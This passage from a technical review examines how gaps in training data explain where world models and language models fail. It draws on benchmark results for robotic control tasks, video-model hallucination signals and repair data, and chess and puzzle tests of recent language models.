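To look for this in trained models, Nam and colleagues held the state constant, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set of nine, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behaviour, such as where the expert normally approaches a block before pushing it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a weaker response to the action doesn't necessarily mean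 a wrong prediction.

### New goals from familiar parts

The *AnyGoal* benchmark trains models on four simulated tasks and tests them on eight variants with the same physics but different goals. Each part of the state and each action should be familiar, and only the combinations should be new. Nam and colleagues checked in three ways that the individual values were familiar. At least 99% of the test values had to fall within the training range, except for angles that wrap around. At least 95% had to be within the 99th percentile of training values' distances from the training average, allowing for spread and correlation. At least 95% also had to lie where the density of the training data was at or above its 1st percentile. Every variant passed. Nam and colleagues used a separate measure to estimate how rare the complete combinations of state and action were in training.

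The researchers tested five models that work from images and three simpler ones that receive the true positions and angles. The table shows how often a planner reached its goal with each of three image models and one true-state model, a transformer. It leaves out the fourth training task, moving between two rooms, where success for these models changed by less than ten percentage points.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | True state |
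|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push a T-shaped block to a target (training)** | 85% | 85% | 74% | 93% |
| Avoid the block | 27% | 85% | 11% | 100% |
| Place the block across the target | 46% | 32% | 41% | 71% |
| Push the block away from the target | 57% | 51% | 42% | 81% |
| **Insert a peg (training)** | 27% | 70% | 35% | 74% |
| Move the arm around the box | 28% | 74% | 37% | 92% |
| Pull the peg out | 6% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
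| **Move a cube (training)** | 31% | 73% | 60% | 30% |
| Move the arm without the cube | 7% | 75% | 89% | 95% |
| Grip the cube by its edges | 27% | 52% | 55% | 19% |

With the true state, success stayed the same or rose whenever the arm or agent only had to move through free space, and fell whenever it had to handle an object. Poor vision therefore can't explain all the failures, but it probably explains many of those in free space, such as LeWorldModel's drop from 85% to 27% when it had to avoid the block.

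The Sensorimotor World Model had no such drop, although it learned from the same recordings. It is also trained to infer the action from two successive internal states, so those states can't discard information about what the action did. However, it takes one past image as input instead of three, so the extra objective may not be the only reason for the difference. The objective didn't prevent failures when the task involved contact.

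Prediction errors show the same split. For the true-state transformer, the error five simulation steps ahead was 1.2 times as large when avoiding the block as on the training task, but 476 times as large when placing the block across the target. The second ratio exaggerates the problem, because the error on the training task was only 0.000005 and the planner still succeeded 71% of the time.

Nam and colleagues didn't train any model on the benchmark's variants, so some of the drop may come from the variants being harder tasks. Pulling out a peg and placing it elsewhere could be difficult even for a model trained to do it. The edge grip also creates a kind of contact that the training data don't contain, so it is more than a new combination of familiar elements.

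### Covering each mechanism

Training data can't include every combination of state and action, but Nam and colleagues prove that it may not need to. In the town, the next junction depends on the current junction and the direction, not on the destination. The usual routes contain all 14 pairs of junction and direction, but only 30 of the 70 legal steps when the destination counts as part of the state.

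The proof divides the state into parts, each with its own mechanism for computing its next value. It makes four assumptions:

- The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and these are the same in training and testing.
- For inputs that occur in training, the model has learned the correct mechanism for each part. It can also tell which regime applies, such as free motion, contact or grasping.
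- Each mechanism depends on only a few parts of the state and action.
- The inputs that each mechanism receives in the test also occur in training, under the same regime.

Suppose the learned mechanisms have errors of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on for their training inputs. A test case that combines those inputs in a new way still gives each mechanism an input it was trained on, so each error stays within its limit, and the total error is at most √(ε₁² + ε₂² + …). With four mechanisms and a limit of 0.01 each, the total error is at most 0.02.

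The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The town's usual routes cover all 14 inputs, but *D* fits the same routes by using the destination instead of the direction. The proof assumes that the model has avoided this mistake and doesn't explain how training would prevent it. Nam and colleagues present the result as one set of sufficient conditions, not as a claim that expert recordings reveal the mechanisms.

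The conditions help explain why free movement and contact differ. Because the block appears in many different places, an expert approaching it probably moves in most directions from most positions, so the data cover how the agent moves by itself. A block's movement depends on its angle, the point of contact and the direction of the push, and the expert data include only some combinations of these. Column addition has the same structure, and the inputs that training has to cover are the digit facts.

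### Predicting where a video model will fail

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied much broader data, with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks and the action recorded at every step. The recordings include random actions, expert behaviour with and without added noise, and people playing at a keyboard. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-weight model on 200 of the tasks. The model turns images into a compact code, predicts the next code from the action, and turns that code back into an image.

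Hansen and Wang call an output a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. The model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with walls from a maze it knows, ignore the action, or drift into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point. They attribute all three failures to gaps in coverage. On maps of four tasks, errors in the image code were concentrated where the training data were sparse.

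Three signals can warn of these failures without access to the right answer:

- how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and back into a code
- how much the model's estimate of the next frame shifts during the last steps of generating it
- how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise

Dividing each signal by the usual amount of movement in the scene makes slow and fast tasks comparable. On 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video.

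But these signals measure the model's uncertainty, not coverage. Hansen and Wang also tested how often various measures ranked a failure above a success, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Measure | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The three signals | 87–89% | 92–94% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 81% | 73% |
| Amount of movement in the scene | 80% | 93% |
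| Number of training frames for the task | 60% | 53% |

The number of frames barely predicted failure, so hours of recording are a poor measure of coverage. Distance to the training examples predicted failure better, but much less well than the model's own uncertainty. For diverging scenes, measuring movement predicted failure as well as the new signals did, which suggests that some scenes are hard to predict however well the data cover them.

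Changing how often the model saw each task gives more direct evidence that coverage matters. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26% of the data, and the 20 with the fewest made up 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training the model without adding recordings, but showed it every task equally often. Its predicted video improved by an average of 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error, and the model became more sensitive to the action.

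### Repair with fifty recordings

The model had not been trained on the other ten tasks. Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings per task from each of several sources, then retrained the model separately on each source's recordings, each time including recordings from ten familiar tasks. The prediction columns show the improvement, in decibels, over repeating the last frame. The task score comes from a planner using the model, and random actions score 0.118.

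| New recordings | Predicting expert behaviour | Predicting human play | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| No action | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the first warning signal | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.362 |
| All sources | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.390 |

The model's main problem was that it couldn't draw the new scenes, so even recordings in which nothing acted greatly improved its predictions. Retraining only the part that predicts the next code, using random actions, left the average across both tests at −11.3 decibels. Retraining the image code as well raised it to +2.7. So a small amount of data can repair a visual gap quickly, but this is weaker evidence about whether the model learned how the new tasks work.

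Random recordings were better than expert ones for predicting human play but worse for predicting expert play, so the best data depended on the behaviour being tested. The planner scored higher with goal-directed data, but it also starts its search from actions suggested by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. If retraining taught that policy to act randomly or do nothing, this would help explain why the scores fell below 0.276 even though the predictions had improved. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the small differences aren't reliable.

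### Language models on altered rules and unfamiliar boards

Nobody outside the companies that train large language models knows exactly what their data contain, so researchers test these models on unusual problems instead of deliberately leaving gaps in the training data. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not the other. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53.

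Newer models have since replaced those, and puzzle solving has improved quickly. In April 2026, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of three sets, one of which used a sudoku variant called Snowflake. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, though these came from a newer version of the generator. On the hardest ordinary sudokus, many of the remaining failures were missing answers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50 puzzles. These results don't show whether newer models would also pass the compression test.

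Rewording the rules of a known game tests whether a model depends on familiar language. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, had four models work out legal moves and later states from formal game rules, sometimes with disguised wording. They report clear progress, but also errors such as invented rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised games such as tic-tac-toe without changing their possible positions and outcomes, and the models played about as well as before. However, the models' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game and could then have used memorised strategies, so this is a weak test of how they handle unfamiliar rules.

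*Witness* (2026) used puzzle games whose rules players normally have to discover by experimenting. When researchers gave Opus-5 the true rules, it solved every level efficiently, so its main difficulty had been finding them. A model can evidently apply rules it has just read to games outside its training data. Smaller models trained on such games also scored higher with the rules, but they more often ran out of space before writing a plan. Open-ended changes are harder for models to handle. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could follow the consequences of counterfactual premises, and all were far from perfect.

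Models can also break familiar chess rules in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models written descriptions of 1,500 positions and asked for the best move. The table shows the share of illegal answers at the lowest available reasoning setting.

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
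|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After 20 random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three groups, so a complete procedure for finding legal moves would work equally well in each. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers were moves in invalid notation, but Pleiss and colleagues also found the overall pattern when they checked a second notation. Random boards differ in other ways too, such as which pieces are under attack, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

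With more reasoning, GPT-5's average loss on the random boards fell by 65%. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the relative gain per token was smallest on these boards. But the absolute gain was largest there, which is equally consistent with the model working through the rules when a position is unfamiliar.

For comparison, the chess transformer of Mészáros and colleagues made legal moves at least 90% of the time on boards that its training games couldn't contain. Its training probably covered each piece's movement far more thoroughly than ordinary text does. Good chess answers alone aren't evidence that a model knows how the pieces move. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that a small model (25 million weights) built only for chess puzzles beat recent chess-trained language models on beginner puzzles.

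### What kind of case is missing

How well coverage predicts failure depends on what the training data lack.

| What is missing | How well coverage predicts failure |
|---|---|
| Rare states | Errors usually increase, but by very different amounts |
| New combinations | Well, if one counts the inputs to each mechanism |
| Greater length | Poorly, unless one also knows the model's design |
| A new goal | Fairly well for contact, poorly for free movement |
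| Cases chosen by an opponent | Average coverage says little |

How well a model handles rare states depends on whether it can learn the relevant rule from common ones, as it can with the basic moves in chess but not with blocking a check.

Length differs from other gaps in coverage because a longer sequence may contain only familiar steps. On the planning puzzles, changing the attention step was enough for the model to handle longer sequences, although counting transitions in the training data would have led to the same prediction with or without the change. A new goal often involves several gaps at once, since the agent may encounter rare states, use unfamiliar combinations and take longer to finish.

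An opponent needs to find only one gap, and the look-ahead opponent in chess often found one even in models that otherwise seldom made illegal moves. A planner can cause the same problem without an opponent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The planner in *AnyGoal* compares 9,000 action sequences, 300 in each of 30 rounds, so even a rare error has many chances to make a bad plan look good.

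### Comparing the repairs

Mixing sources gave Hansen and Wang their best score on new tasks (0.390). But the mixture contained more recordings than any single source, so this result doesn't show that variety caused the gain. On the ten familiar tasks, the mixture scored 0.308, below human play (0.384) and expert data (0.355). Mixing also fails if all the sources share a shortcut, as with the two samplers of logic problems.

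Adding rare cases works best when researchers know which cases are missing. Adding examples with long carries helped transformers learn addition, and equal sampling helped the video model. But making all step counts equally common ruined several of the Collatz models, so the common cases must remain frequent enough for learning to start. Hansen and Wang's warning signals can be used to find missing cases that nobody has listed. Recordings chosen with one of these signals led to a higher task score than random recordings (0.325 against 0.228), and choosing them required no expert or human player.

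Noise helps only if it changes what the model has to learn. The traffic delays in the noisy Manhattan routes didn't change this, because every driver still headed efficiently for the destination. An interrupted expert, like the driver in the town who finds a street closed, produces a route that shows both an unusual step and how to recover from it. Such a route therefore contradicts both *D* and the count predictor.

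Hansen and Wang built their data on this principle. They reversed, dropped or repeated some of the expert's actions, then let the expert take over again. This adds actions the expert would never choose but stays close to states that matter for the task, which random behaviour may seldom reach. They didn't train a model without these interruptions, so the size of the interruptions' effect is unknown.

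Some evidence also suggests that broad training before expert training helps. Using the video model before it was trained on any recordings of the new tasks, the planner scored 0.276, more than twice the score of random actions. Training on expert recordings then raised the score to 0.362. Hansen and Wang didn't train a new model on those recordings alone, so they didn't measure how much the broad first stage helped. In the grammar experiment on Wikipedia text, training on the informative sentences in an earlier stage helped, but mainly when the two stages shared vocabulary.

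Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers. *Generalization or Memorization?* reports that putting a move verifier in the loop substantially improved the legality and accuracy of language models' answers to chess puzzles. This requires a program that already encodes the rules, so it can't replace training data where the model is supposed to discover them.
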